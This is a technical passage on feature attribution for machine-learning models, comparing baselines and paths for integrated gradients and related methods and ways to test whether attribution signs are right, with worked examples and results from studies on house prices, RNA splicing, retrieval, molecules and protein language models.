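The attribution methods differ as well, and the first-order estimate may have particular trouble with zero. Suppose a model divides an embedding by its length and outputs the first coordinate of the result. For the embedding $(3, 4)$, which has length 5, the output is 0.6. Making the vector longer or shorter doesn't change the output, so the gradient, $(0.128, -0.096)$, is perpendicular to the embedding. The first-order score against the zero vector is

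$$0.128 \times 3 - 0.096 \times 4 = 0,$$

as if the word had no effect. Against the null vector $(0, 5)$, for which the output is 0, the same gradient gives a score of +0.48, fairly close to the true difference of 0.6.

Qwen models normalise word vectors in a similar way before the first attention layer, without adding a position vector beforehand. They carry the original vector forward, so the scores don't vanish completely. The estimate could still miss much of a word's effect. RoBERTa, like BERT, adds a position vector before normalising, so shrinking the word vector still changes the normalised result, and integrated gradients can capture that change. This may be why zero worked better in Padua. However, integrating from zero did no better than gradient times input in the planted-word tests on BERT.

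## Using real examples as the baseline and along the path

The fixed vectors in these two studies are unrealistic baselines, because no real text consists of zero vectors or of a hundred padding tokens. An analyst can avoid this problem by comparing a house with other houses and a review with other reviews. But the peculiarities of any single house or review would affect the scores, so most methods of this kind average the scores over many real examples used as baselines.

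### Averaging over many baselines

Let $Q$ be the distribution the baselines come from, and let $\phi_i(x, x')$ be the score of feature $i$ against one baseline $x'$. The averaged score is

$$\bar\phi_i = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim Q}\big[\phi_i(x, x')\big].$$

For each baseline, completeness makes the scores sum to $f(x) - f(x')$. The prediction $f(x)$ is the same every time, so averaging over the baselines gives

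$$\sum_i \bar\phi_i = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim Q}\big[f(x')\big].$$

Scores averaged over several baselines sum to the prediction minus the average baseline prediction. Suppose an analyst compares the 317,000-dollar house with two others, which the model prices at 250,000 and 298,000 dollars. The scores sum to 67,000 dollars against the first and 19,000 against the second. The averaged scores sum to 43,000 dollars, which is 317,000 minus the average baseline prediction of 274,000.

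Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, show that several popular versions of Shapley values are also averages of this kind and differ only in $Q$.

Expected Gradients, which Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, introduced, takes $Q$ to be the whole training set, $D$. It averages integrated gradients over the baselines and, to save time, samples the point on the line as well:

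$$\bar\phi_i = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D,\ \alpha \sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\right].$$

Each draw picks a random training example and a random point between it and the input, and needs only one gradient. With 300 gradients, an analyst could take 300 steps from one baseline or one step from each of 300 baselines. The second option covers more baselines with the same number of gradients, but completeness then holds only approximately. It also gives no accurate score for any individual baseline, so the analyst can't check whether different baselines give similar scores.

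Erion and colleagues compared Expected Gradients with ordinary integrated gradients in 18 tests on synthetic data. Expected Gradients did better in 17 of them, but the margins were small. In one test, for example, it scored 3.73 and integrated gradients scored 3.67, while random attributions scored 0.03.

### Why the average input misses the average prediction

Averaging the training examples first and using the result as a single baseline would take much less computation. In a linear model this gives the same scores, because the average of $w_i(x_i - x'_i)$ is $w_i$ times the difference between $x_i$ and the average $x'_i$. In a nonlinear model, the output for the average input generally differs from the average output, as it did in the auction with bids of 0 or 1,000.

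Hentschel illustrates the difference with the function

$$f(x) = (x_1 - 1)^2 + x_2,$$

where both features are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and variance 1. At the average input, $(0, 0)$, the output is 1. But the average of $(x_1 - 1)^2$ is the squared distance of the mean from 1, plus the variance, or $1 + 1 = 2$. The average output is therefore 2. The average input leaves out the variance, and collecting more data doesn't help.

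Expected Gradients gets the total right because it averages outputs instead of inputs. However, many of its baselines have predictions far above or below the mean. Hentschel wants every baseline to be neutral by itself, which for regression means a prediction equal to the mean outcome, $f_0$. His method, Canonical Integrated Gradients, averages over real examples with predictions close to $f_0$. Example $i$ gets a preliminary weight proportional to

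$$\exp\left(-\frac12\left(\frac{f(x_i) - f_0}{\tau}\right)^2\right).$$

The bandwidth $\tau$ controls how quickly a review's weight falls as its prediction moves away from the mean rating. If the mean rating is 3.50 stars and $\tau$ is 0.1, a review with a prediction of 3.40 gets 61% of the weight of one at 3.50, and a review at 3.90 gets 0.03%. The method then adjusts the weights slightly so that the weighted average prediction is exactly $f_0$. This is impossible if all the predictions are on the same side of $f_0$, which would suggest that the model is badly calibrated or that the data have changed.

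In the toy regression, Hentschel averaged the scores over a million inputs:

| Baseline | Average baseline prediction | Mean score of $x_1$ | Mean score of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average input | 1 | +1.00 | 0.00 |
| All data (Expected Gradients) | 2 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Neutral data (Canonical Integrated Gradients) | 2 | +0.44 | −0.44 |

The last two rows have the same total but divide it differently. Most of the data lie near $(0, 0)$, where the output is about 1, so inputs with an output of 2 tend to have a higher $x_2$ than usual. Their average $x_2$ is 0.44.

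This difference changes the sign of some attributions. In this model, the score of $x_2$ is its value minus its average over the baselines, so when $x_2 = 0.2$, the score is +0.20 against all the data and −0.24 against the neutral data. The sign flips for the inputs with $x_2$ between 0 and 0.44, about 17% of the total. Both sets of baselines consist of real examples and have the same average prediction, so we can't use realism or the reference value to decide which sign is right.

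Hentschel calls the difference a bias in Expected Gradients, but it is a bias only if the goal is to compare with neutral examples. Neutral baselines have a less disputable practical advantage, since scores vary less between them than between random baselines. In the toy regression, Expected Gradients therefore needs 3.83 times as many baselines for the same precision.

### House prices in Ames

Hentschel also tested the method on 2,930 house sales in Ames, Iowa. He trained a neural network on half of them to predict the logarithm of the price, then explained its predictions for the other half. Its $R^2$ on that second half was 0.785. The mean log price was 12.014, or about 165,000 dollars. For a house with average features, the network predicted 11.948, or about 154,500 dollars, so an analyst who used that house as the baseline would compare each prediction with a price about 6% too low.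 A random sample of 1,000 houses came much closer, averaging 12.002, and Canonical Integrated Gradients matched the mean exactly.

The methods agreed closely on which features matter in general. Across features, the mean absolute scores from Canonical Integrated Gradients correlated at 0.996 with those from Expected Gradients and at 0.995 with those from the average house. The methods agreed less about individual houses, where the scores typically differed by 15–16% of their overall size and the most important feature was different for 17–20% of houses. Hentschel doesn't report how many scores changed sign.

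Canonical Integrated Gradients took 1.5 seconds to explain 1,000 houses, compared with 18.7 seconds for Expected Gradients, because it needed only 123 baselines instead of 1,000. With 17 baselines, the correlation with the full calculation was still above 0.992. For a model this close to linear, the choice among reasonable sets of real houses has little effect on the general ranking of features, but it can change the explanation a seller receives for one house.

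### Comparing with a contrasting group

If the user has a particular comparison in mind, $Q$ can be the group that represents it. Merrick and Taly explain why a model rejected a loan application from someone with a high income. The model estimates the risk of default, and its estimate for this applicant was 0.28. They compared the application with all applications and then with only the accepted ones:

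| | Against all applications | Against accepted applications |
|---|---|---|
| Average baseline prediction | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Recently opened accounts | +0.10 | +0.11 |
| Address | +0.03 | +0.04 |
| Debt relative to income | 0.00 | +0.03 |
| Credit score | 0.00 | +0.02 |
| Income | 0.00 | +0.02 |

Debt, credit score and income seem irrelevant in the first comparison but account for 0.07 of the extra risk in the second. The first comparison includes other rejected applications, which don't help the applicant see how to be accepted. But because the accepted group has such low predictions, every score in the second column is positive, as often happens when the reference value is far from the prediction.

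Each example also has to be realistic as a whole. Merrick and Taly tried a version of Shapley values that draws each feature's baseline value uniformly from its full range, using a model that predicts whether an adult earns more than 50,000 dollars a year. For one person, the method attributed almost the entire score to capital gains, although that person, like over 90% of the people in the data, had none. Nearly every artificial baseline had a large capital gain, so the attribution mostly reflected the person's lack of one.

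A contrasting group can supply baselines in a learned embedding space too. In *Contrastive Integrated Gradients*, Vu, Vo and colleagues (2025) explain models that detect tumours in microscope slides from an embedding of each small patch. For a slide with a tumour, they use patches from slides without one as baselines. They reject the zero vector because it may carry an unintended meaning, the dataset mean because it favours the more common class, and random patches because they may come from the same class as the slide.

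Their choice of baseline works with ordinary integrated gradients, but their own attribution formula is unsuitable for signed regression scores because it explains the squared distance between the model's outputs for the input and the baseline. The attributions would total +4 whether the prediction was 2 stars above the baseline or 2 stars below it, so a positive score would no longer mean that a feature raised the prediction. Hentschel's method, which is also abbreviated CIG, does keep the direction of the difference.

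### What an average can hide

Suppose a linear model adds 1 star for the word "cheap". The word in the same position subtracts 1 star in one baseline review and adds 3 in another. The word "the" adds nothing, and neither do the baseline words in its position.

| | Against baseline 1 | Against baseline 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| "cheap" | +2 | −2 | 0 |
| "the" | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The averages are identical, but "cheap" made a large difference in both comparisons, in opposite directions. The average correctly measures how "cheap" compares with the two baseline words together, but it would be wrong to conclude from it that the model ignores the word.

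Merrick and Taly found a real case in a regression model that predicts hourly bicycle rentals. For a prediction of 210 rentals, the hour of the day had an average score of only +3, compared with +47 for temperature. Yet the hour had the largest absolute score of all five features in more than 60% of the comparisons with single baselines. Its scores were spread widely on both sides of zero.

They recommend checking the variance or the interquartile range before relying on a mean. A confidence interval for the mean serves a different purpose. With $N$ randomly chosen baselines, the 95% interval is

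$$\bar\phi_i \pm \frac{1.96\, s_i}{\sqrt{N}},$$

where $s_i$ is the standard deviation of the feature's scores across baselines. For 100 baselines, the hour's average score was −10, with an interval from −36 to 15, so even its sign was uncertain. The width of that interval implies a standard deviation of about 130 rentals. With the full test set, the interval shrank to between 0.0 and 5.1. More baselines make the mean more precise, but they don't make the individual comparisons agree. The analyst should report both the interval and the spread, and for signed scores the share of baselines that gave a positive score is an easy addition.

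When baselines disagree, grouping them can show why. Merrick and Taly sorted baselines into five clusters with similar scores, for a well-educated person to whom the income model gave a surprisingly low chance of earning more than 50,000 dollars:

| Share of baselines | Average baseline prediction | Score of education |
|---|---|---|
| 55.3% | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| 28.0% | 0.31 | +0.08 |
| 10.2% | 0.67 | −0.15 |
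| 4.4% | 0.99 | −0.06 |
| 2.1% | 0.67 | −0.47 |
| All | 0.24 | −0.01 |

Education seems almost irrelevant on average, but it raised this person's prediction relative to more than a quarter of the baselines and lowered it relative to about a sixth.

The order of operations also matters for summaries over a dataset. Hentschel averages over baselines before taking absolute values, which gives "cheap" an importance of 0. Taking absolute values first would give it 2. Both orders can be useful, but they measure different things, so a report should say which one it uses.

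### Baselines for RNA splicing

The choice between a zero baseline and real examples had a large effect in a study of RNA splicing. When a cell processes RNA, it joins segments called exons and may include or skip a particular one. *Enhanced Integrated Gradients* (Jha, Aicher and colleagues, 2020) explains the predictions of a model with continuous outputs, which predicts what proportion of the RNA includes an exon and how much this differs between tissues. The model first compresses 1,357 features of the RNA into a vector in a smaller learned space, called a latent space, and predicts from that vector. The compressing network is half of an autoencoder. The other half, the decoder, turns a latent vector back into features.

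The researchers wanted to find the features that distinguish exons with unusual inclusion in the brain. They combined closely related features into 781 groups and compared the groups' absolute scores for these exons with those for a random set. With integrated gradients along a straight line, the number of statistically significant groups depended heavily on the baseline:

| Baseline | What it represents | Significant groups |
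|---|---|---|
| All features zero | An impossible exon, with a length of zero | 0 |
| Latent zero, decoded | Roughly the average of the autoencoder's training data | 73 |
| Median of a contrasting group | Real exons that every tissue includes, near the middle of their group | 621 |

A zero vector is more useful in the second baseline than in the methods for word embeddings because the decoder converts it into an exon's features, which a biologist can inspect. An embedding table has no decoder, so an analyst can't look up what sentence a set of zero vectors represents.

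Jha and colleagues caution that finding more features doesn't necessarily make a method better, since nobody knows the true number. So they checked whether each method's significant features included more known splicing regulators than chance would predict. Features from the median baseline were more enriched in known regulators than those from Deep SHAP, while features from the decoded zero were about equally enriched.

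The check is fair to Deep SHAP, which also used exons from the contrasting group as its baselines. It is less fair to the decoded zero, because the researchers chose the list of known regulators by comparing brain exons with exons that every tissue includes, and the median baseline makes the same comparison.

They also trained new models using only the significant features. Accuracy stopped improving after about 70 to 100 groups, so the 621 groups from the median baseline predicted splicing hardly better than a much shorter list. Many of the extra groups may be real but redundant. The zero baseline clearly missed something, but the counts don't show that the median baseline is eight times as good as the decoded zero. They also don't show whether any of the signs are right, because the significance test used absolute scores.

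### Reference documents for a search engine

The case for real examples is weaker for text. Fernando, Singh and Anand (2019), in *A study on the Interpretability of Neural Retrieval Models using DeepSHAP*, explain three neural networks that score how relevant a document is to a search query. They kept the query fixed and compared each document with five kinds of reference document:

- tokens outside the model's vocabulary
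- very common words
- words unlikely to occur in documents that match the query
- a random document from outside the top 1,000 results
- a random document from the bottom of the top 1,000

The last two references are real documents. The researchers explained the top three results for each of 50 difficult queries and compared the lists of most important words that each reference produced. For most pairs of references, the lists overlapped by less than 50%. One document, about clashes between cults and student activists at a Nigerian university, matched the query "cult lifestyles". All five references identified "cult" as an important word. Words such as "followers" and "fraternities" ranked highly when the reference consisted of out-of-vocabulary tokens, whereas "numbers", "english" and "college" ranked highly when it was the low-ranked document.

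To test accuracy, Fernando and colleagues measured how many of LIME's ten most important words appeared among Deep SHAP's top 50. For one network, the share ranged, depending on the reference, from 64% with the low-ranked document to 89% with words unlikely to match the query. Real documents were not the best reference for any of the three networks. Agreement with LIME is only indirect evidence of accuracy, because LIME is itself an attribution method. The comparison also ignored the signs of the scores.

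The out-of-vocabulary reference also differed across the three networks. One represented these tokens as zero vectors, another used the average of all embeddings, and the third filtered them out. An analyst who reports the baseline as "unknown words" therefore has to say how the model processes them.

### Texts don't line up

Integrated gradients moves each position's vector from the baseline to the input. When one review is the baseline for another, the method therefore compares their third words, even though words in the same position don't represent the same feature. In a table of houses, by contrast, the third column is the distance to the station for every house.

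Suppose a linear model uses the same weights at every position, so it ignores word order. "Lovely" adds 0.9 stars, "clean" adds 0.4, and "room" and "view" add nothing. The analyst explains "clean room" against a baseline text with the words "lovely" and "view":

| Baseline text | "clean" | "room" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| lovely view | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| view lovely | +0.4 | −0.9 | −0.5 |

Reversing the word order of the baseline changes the sign of the attribution for "clean", although the model gives both orders the same rating. In the second row, "room" gets a large negative score only because it takes the place of "lovely".

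Averaging over many texts reduces the effect of these accidental pairings. In this linear model, this is the same as comparing each word's embedding with the average embedding at that position in real texts, which gives common words more weight than the vocabulary mean does. In a nonlinear model, the pairings can still matter, and a handful of baselines won't average them out.

It is also better to choose baselines about as long as the input. To match a 40-word review with a 100-word baseline, the analyst has to cut the baseline, perhaps just before its verdict, or pad the review. A 10-word baseline needs about 30 padding or mask tokens, which bring back the problems of fixed vectors. If some cutting or padding is unavoidable, the analyst should run the model on the altered texts and use those outputs in the completeness check. Hentschel's weights should also use these outputs, because a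 review with a neutral rating may no longer be neutral without its last sentence.

Shapley values avoid points between embeddings but have a related problem, because they mix words from the two texts. This produces combinations such as "clean view" and, with longer texts, nonsense. In *A Canonical Background Distribution for Shapley Attribution*, Hentschel acknowledges that neutral baselines don't make such mixtures realistic. He tested his methods on tables and images of digits, where positions line up, but not on text.

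### What lies between two words

Even if both texts are real, the straight line between their embeddings passes through vectors that belong to no word. If two word vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular, their midpoint is 0.71 away from each and 1.22 away from a third word vector of length 1 that is perpendicular to both. Integrated gradients uses the model's slopes at these points, even though training never required the model to produce sensible outputs there.

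The "not good" model shows how this can affect signs. For real texts, $g$ and $n$ are always 0 or 1, so squaring either of them changes nothing. The following three models therefore give the same output for all four texts ("good", "not", "not good" and the empty text). Integrated gradients from the empty text still gives "good" three different scores:

| Model | "good" | "not" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
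| $g - 2gn$ | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| $g - 2g^2n$ | −0.33 | −0.67 | −1 |
| $g - 2gn^2$ | +0.33 | −1.33 | −1 |

No experiment on real texts could distinguish these models, yet "good" has a negative attribution in one and a positive attribution in another. Shapley values and substitution scores are the same for all three because they use only the four real texts.

The path made a large difference in the splicing study when the baseline was unrealistic. Jha and colleagues found no significant groups along a straight line from the zero baseline, but found 488 along a path through neighbouring training examples. With the median baseline, they found a similar number along every path they tried. This suggests that a realistic baseline reduces the need for a special path, at least for aligned inputs.

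### Paths that stay near real words

*Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* (Sanyal and Ren, 2021) replaces the straight line with a series of points near real words. Starting from the input word, the method picks an anchor from the word's nearest neighbours in the embedding table. It then adjusts any coordinate of the anchor that doesn't lie between the input word's value and the baseline's, which gives the first point. The search continues from the anchor until the path has the required number of points, and the method adds up slope times distance along the path.

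The adjustment keeps each coordinate moving in one direction. Sanyal and Ren need this for their approximation of the integral, but it also prevents the sign errors that can occur when a path turns back. Suppose a coordinate rises by 2 where the slope is 1, then falls by 1 where the slope is 5. Its contribution is $2 - 5 = -3$, although the coordinate ended higher and the slope was always positive.

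They tested the method on three language models and three sets of film reviews, using padding as the baseline. The method beat integrated gradients and other gradient methods in eight of the nine combinations. For DistilBERT on short reviews, one way of choosing anchors reduced the average distance from the nearest real word from 0.344 to 0.229 and raised comprehensiveness from 0.248 to 0.310.

Being closer to real words may not be the main reason for the improvement. Across the nine combinations, distance from real words had an average correlation of only 0.32 with log-odds, a measure of explanation quality. Anchors chosen at random from the whole vocabulary also did well. For DistilBERT on long reviews, they improved log-odds from −0.446 to −0.834 (lower is better), close to the −0.878 reached by the best version of the careful search. People also preferred the new explanations, but the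 highlights they saw showed only the size of each score. All the models were classifiers, so these results provide little evidence about signed scores in regression.

Sinha Roy and Kundu point out that a path from anchor to anchor can move far from both endpoints. Their variant, Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients, places evenly spaced points on the straight line and then picks a real word near each one. For DistilBERT on short reviews, it raised comprehensiveness to 0.389, compared with 0.301 for the earlier method in their tests. But they also replaced the padding baseline with mask, and that change alone greatly improved ordinary integrated gradients in Enguehard's tests. The new path may therefore have contributed little to the gain.

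Both methods can have large completeness errors. Sinha Roy and Kundu report median errors of 15% to 31% of the output difference for their variant, and 30% to 110% for the original. For the original on DistilBERT and short reviews, they found a median error of 33%, whereas Sanyal and Ren had reported an average of about 5%. If a predicted rating is one star above the baseline, an error of 25% leaves a quarter of a star unexplained, which is more than many words contribute. Adding stops in the usual way doesn't help, because it sends the path past different words and can increase the error. It is better to insert points halfway between the existing stops. In Sanyal and Ren's test, doing this three times reduced the error from 4.9% to 1.9% and hardly increased the distance from real words.

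## Testing whether the signs are right

A set of scores can add up to the right total and still contain wrong signs. To check the signs, an analyst can replace words and run the model again. The prediction should fall when a positively scored word is replaced and rise when a negatively scored word is replaced.

### A signed replacement test

The test has five steps:

1. Compute the scores with one baseline and set aside any that are smaller than the completeness gap.
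2. Replace the words with the highest positive scores and check that the output falls.
3. Restore those words, replace the ones with the most negative scores and check that the output rises.
4. Repeat the checks on single words and with several different replacements.
5. Recompute the scores with every baseline and report the share of words that keep the same sign throughout. This share is the sign stability.

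Suppose that a model predicts 3.40 stars for the review "charming hotel but noisy street". These invented scores, in stars, come from integrated gradients with three baselines:

| Word | Mask token | Padding token | Vocabulary mean | Same sign throughout? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| charming | +0.70 | +0.55 | +0.80 | Yes |
| hotel | +0.10 | −0.15 | +0.20 | No |
| but | −0.25 | −0.10 | −0.30 | Yes |
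| noisy | −0.60 | −0.85 | −0.45 | Yes |
| street | +0.15 | +0.05 | −0.10 | No |
| Sum | +0.10 | −0.50 | +0.15 | |

The sums differ because the model's outputs for the three baselines are 3.30, 3.90 and 3.25 stars. Three of the five words keep their sign, so the sign stability is 60%. The two that change have small scores. With the mask baseline, the absolute scores total 1.80 stars, and the three stable words account for 1.55, or 86%. Both percentages are worth reporting, because an unstable sign matters less on a score of 0.10 than on one of 0.70.

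The analyst then tests the scores from the mask baseline. These are the model's outputs after each replacement, also invented, to compare with the original 3.40:

| Words replaced | Expected change | Mask token | Padding token | Vocabulary mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| charming, street | Fall | 2.85 | 3.00 | 2.80 |
| noisy, but | Rise | 4.15 | 4.30 | 4.05 |
| charming | Fall | 2.70 | 2.90 | 2.65 |
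| street | Fall | 3.55 | 3.50 | 3.60 |
| hotel | Fall | 3.35 | 3.45 | 3.30 |
| but | Rise | 3.60 | 3.50 | 3.65 |
| noisy | Rise | 4.00 | 4.20 | 3.90 |

Both pairs pass, but "street" fails when the analyst replaces it alone. Its score is positive, so replacing it should lower the output, but the output rises every time. Replacing the pair together didn't reveal this because "charming" has a much larger effect. "Hotel" passes with two replacements but fails with padding.

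A score can fail the test even if the program computed it correctly. For the "not good" model with a sigmoid, integrated gradients gave "good" +0.58 stars, yet replacing "good" raised the rating from 1.07 to 3 stars. The score is correct by the method's definition, but a reader can't use its sign to predict the effect of replacing the word.

The test also needs a control. If every replacement lowered the predicted rating by 0.3 stars because the model predicts lower ratings for broken text, words with positive scores would nearly always pass and words with slightly negative scores would fail. The analyst should therefore also replace random words, and report separate pass rates for positive and negative scores.

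A sign can be stable across baselines and still be wrong if all the baselines have the same fault. It can also change between baselines without any error, as it did for "quick" in the linear example. When stability is low, readers need to know the baseline to interpret the sign.

### Why absolute changes can't reveal a wrong sign

Replacing "street" with the mask token raises the output by 0.15, so the word was lowering the output, yet its score is +0.15. A test that compares only absolute values counts this as perfect agreement. The versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency in the Padua study have this weakness.

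*BEExAI* (Sithakoul, Meftah and Feutry, 2024) compares attribution methods on tabular data. For regression, it uses the absolute values of both the scores and the changes in output. They reason that a classifier's probability should fall when its most important features are removed, whereas a regression output can move either way. Reversing the sign of every score would therefore not change the faithfulness correlation, which measures how closely the scores track changes in output. For a neural network on a regression dataset about diamonds, this correlation was 0.884 for Shapley values, 0.838 for integrated gradients and 0.302 for plain gradients.

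Sithakoul and colleagues also tried keeping the signs of the scores and found the results less satisfactory. When they removed features from the most positive score to the most negative, their measure changed noticeably at first, then slightly, then noticeably again. But accurate signed scores should produce this pattern, because the features with the largest effects are at the two ends of the ranking. A plot of the output itself would have been more informative, because the output should fall at the start and rise at the end if the signs are right.

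### The replacement favours its own baseline

Even a signed test needs a replacement for each word. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) show that the choice of replacement can determine which attribution method does best, even for a linear model.

They examine the deletion score, a common test for image classifiers. The analyst replaces features one at a time, starting with the highest-scoring, and adds up the outputs:

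$$\text{Deletion}(x, u) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} f\big(\Pi(x, u_{1:i})\big).$$

Here $u$ is the order of replacement, and $\Pi(x, u_{1:i})$ is the input after the first $i$ replacements. A lower total is better because it means the output fell quickly.

In a linear model, replacing feature $i$ with zero lowers the output by $w_i x_i$. A feature replaced early is missing for more steps, so replacing features in descending order of $w_i x_i$ gives the lowest total output across the steps. The paper's first proposition is that gradient times input, integrated gradients, occlusion and RISE (which scores features by averaging the output over random masks) are therefore optimal for this test. The second proposition covers a test that instead adds random noise between 0 and 1 to each feature. The noise changes the output by $w_i/2$ on average, so the best order depends only on the weights, and the paper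 names plain gradients and SmoothGrad as optimal.

The second proposition has the direction reversed. The noise averages $+\tfrac12$, so it raises the output wherever a weight is positive, and the lowest total comes from starting with the lowest weight, not the highest. The main point survives, because the two tests still call for different orders. For example, let $f = x_1 + 3x_2$ and the input be $(1, 2)$, so the output is 7:

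| First feature replaced | Deletion score with zero | Average deletion score with noise |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 6 + 0 = 6 | 7.5 + 9 = 16.5 |
| $x_2$ | 1 + 0 = 1 | 8.5 + 9 = 17.5 |

Starting with $x_2$ is better in the first test and worse in the second, for the same model and input.

The signed replacement test is circular in the same way. In a linear model, replacing feature $i$ with $b_i$ lowers the output by exactly $w_i(x_i - b_i)$, which is the feature's score against the baseline $b$. Replacing "quick" with the zero vector lowers the earlier model's output from 0.3 to −0.1, which matches its score of +0.4. Replacing it with $(0.7, 0.1)$ raises the output to 0.5, which matches its score of −0.2. The scores from both baselines pass, so the test can't show which baseline to use. If the analyst tests one baseline's scores using the other baseline as the replacement, the test fails for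 the words whose signs differ between the two. In a deep network, a failure could also come from interactions or a faulty calculation.

Picard and colleagues then tested more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 photographs with ResNet50, an image classifier. The ranking of methods by deletion score depended heavily on the replacement. They also measured the insertion score, which starts with a fully replaced image and restores the highest-scoring pixels first. Its rankings were more stable across 11 replacements and 14,000 explanations, but this was because about 80% of the score came from off-distribution images, so a method could do well by quickly restoring anything the network recognised. Most of the deletion score came from images closer to the training data. Subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score, an earlier remedy for unstable rankings, didn't stabilise them.

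They construct a replacement for each model by searching for an image that brings the activations in the network's penultimate layer as close to zero as possible, while keeping the strength of each spatial frequency at the dataset average. Standard replacements either left information in the image or pushed it far from the training data, and the new one offered a better compromise. They advise against filling gaps with a generative model because it can restore the evidence that was removed. If a classifier recognises huskies by the snow behind them, the generator will replace the snow with more snow. A language model that fills in a masked "not" could do the same.

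For regression, the proposed replacement may give an output far from any reference value the user cares about, because when the penultimate activations are zero, the output is the constant in the final layer. The replacement also doesn't remove the circularity, since in a linear model it would favour scores that use the same image as their baseline. A more practical precaution is to test with several replacements, including at least one that was not used to compute the scores.

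### Tests with known answers

Researchers who design a dataset know what each feature should contribute. In *Benchmarks for interpretation of QSAR models*, Matveieva and Polishchuk (2021) designed six datasets using molecules from a chemical database. In one of them, each nitrogen atom adds 1 to the target value, each oxygen atom subtracts 1, and all other atoms contribute nothing. The researchers trained several kinds of model on 6,893 molecules and scored each atom by removing it and measuring the change in the model's output.

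To test the scores, they counted how many of a molecule's $n$ nitrogen atoms were among its $n$ highest-scoring atoms, and did the same for oxygen at the bottom of the ranking. Three models predicted the output about equally well, but their atom scores differed greatly:

| Model | $R^2$ on test molecules | Nitrogen atoms found at the top |
|---|---|---|
| Partial least squares | 0.96 | 100% |
| Gradient boosting | 0.96 | 95% |
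| Graph neural network | 0.97 | 62% |

The results for oxygen were similar. The graph network often gave high scores to atoms attached to nitrogen and low scores to carbon atoms next to oxygen. It sometimes gave a negative score to the nitrogen in a nitro group, which also contains oxygen.

This benchmark tests direction only through the ranking of the scores. Reversing the sign of every score would put the oxygen atoms at the top and change the result, but adding 5 to every score would make all the oxygen scores positive without changing it. Matveieva and Polishchuk also measured the numerical error of the scores, which would reveal such a shift, but they consider the ranking more useful in practice.

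The known answer describes the data, though, and the model may have learned something else. In another dataset, every molecule had equal numbers of nitrogen and oxygen atoms, and each of these atoms contributed 0.5 to the output. A model could therefore predict the output by counting only one of the two elements. With one gradient boosting model, oxygen atoms always ranked at the top and nitrogen atoms never did. Those scores don't match how the researchers built the data, but they may accurately reflect what the model learned. Matveieva and Polishchuk aren't certain whether the graph network's poor result comes from the network or from the removal method.

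Their tests also show a weakness of replacing one feature at a time. In one classification task, a molecule was active if it contained at least one amide group. For one model, the share of amide atoms ranked at the top fell from 98% in molecules with one amide group to 69% in molecules with two, because removing one group left the molecule active. The same can happen in a review that praises a hotel twice, so an analyst should test groups of words as well as single words.

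The study of the Lorenz-63 system tests signs more directly. Because the equations are known, Higgs and colleagues could calculate the exact derivative of the true forecast with respect to each starting value. They built three sets of reference scores from it: the derivative itself, the derivative multiplied by the state, and the derivative integrated along a path from the average state. They compared the signs of the network's scores with those of the references at 500 points, for three inputs and three outputs. They left out the quarter of the reference values closest to zero, where the sign is mostly numerical noise.

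| Comparison | Share of signs that agree | Correlation of magnitudes |
|---|---|---|
| With the reference for the same kind of method | 0.90–1.00 | 0.86–0.99 |
| With the reference for another kind of method | 0.65–0.76 | 0.19–0.33 |

The magnitude correlations for matching references exclude the alpha-beta rule, which did worse. Even the wrong reference gives sign agreement well above 50%, so 70% agreement is weak evidence that a method measures what was intended. Higgs and colleagues attribute this agreement to the equations fixing the sign of each derivative, but that can't be the whole explanation, because multiplying a derivative by a negative state reverses its sign.

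The references describe the physics, not the network, so attribution scores may disagree with them because the network learned the physics incorrectly. In the stable parts of the system, the forecasts were most accurate but the scores agreed least with the physics. Forecast errors grow slowly there, so a network can predict well without having learned the right sensitivities.

A protein language model treats a protein as a text in which each amino acid, or residue, is a token with a learned embedding. Yao, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Residue-Level Attributions in Protein Language Models Do Not Recover Allergen Epitopes*, trained classifiers to predict whether a protein causes allergies, then checked whether the highest-scoring residues were in the protein's known epitopes, the segments that the immune system recognises. They used 61 allergenic proteins kept out of training, in which about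 a quarter of the residues were in known epitopes.

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen epitope residue scores higher than a randomly chosen residue from elsewhere, so 0.5 is chance. The last column takes as many top residues as the protein has epitope residues:

| Source of the scores | AUROC | Top residues that are in epitopes |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 0.501 | 25.0% |
| Integrated gradients from a zero vector | 0.476 | 21.6% |
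| Replacing each residue with the mask token | 0.496 | 23.5% |
| Separate output trained to find epitopes | 0.634 | 34.5% |

The classifier behind the second and third rows was very accurate, with an AUROC of 0.970 for whole proteins. The integrated gradients scores also passed a deletion test. Masking the 40% of residues with the highest scores lowered the predicted probability by 0.238 on average, whereas masking random residues raised it by 0.023. This result is somewhat inflated, because Yao and colleagues chose the 40% cutoff for giving the best result on most of the same proteins. Still, the scores seem to identify residues that affect the model's predictions, but not the ones important to the immune response.

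This study doesn't test signs. Its integrated gradients scores are sums of absolute values over the embedding's coordinates, so they are all positive. The masking scores are signed, but the database marks only where epitopes are, not which residues make a protein less allergenic. The models are also classifiers. For signed scores in regression, the study is mainly a warning against judging a model's explanation by whether it agrees with expert knowledge.

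### A positive score with a falling response

People often assume that increasing a feature with a positive score would raise the output further. A function of one feature shows why this can be wrong. Let

$$f(x) = 2x - x^2,$$

with a baseline of 0 and an input of 1.5. The output is 0 at the baseline and 0.75 at the input, so every complete method must give the feature +0.75. But the output peaks at $x = 1$ and is already falling at 1.5. Increasing the feature to 1.6 lowers the output to 0.64.

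Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a general result of this kind. It applies under four conditions:

- The method satisfies completeness.
- The method is linear, which here means that if the model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and Shapley values satisfy both this condition and completeness.
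- The feature can vary continuously around its current value, and at least part of the baseline lies outside the small range that the user asks about.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Ordinary ReLU networks usually are.

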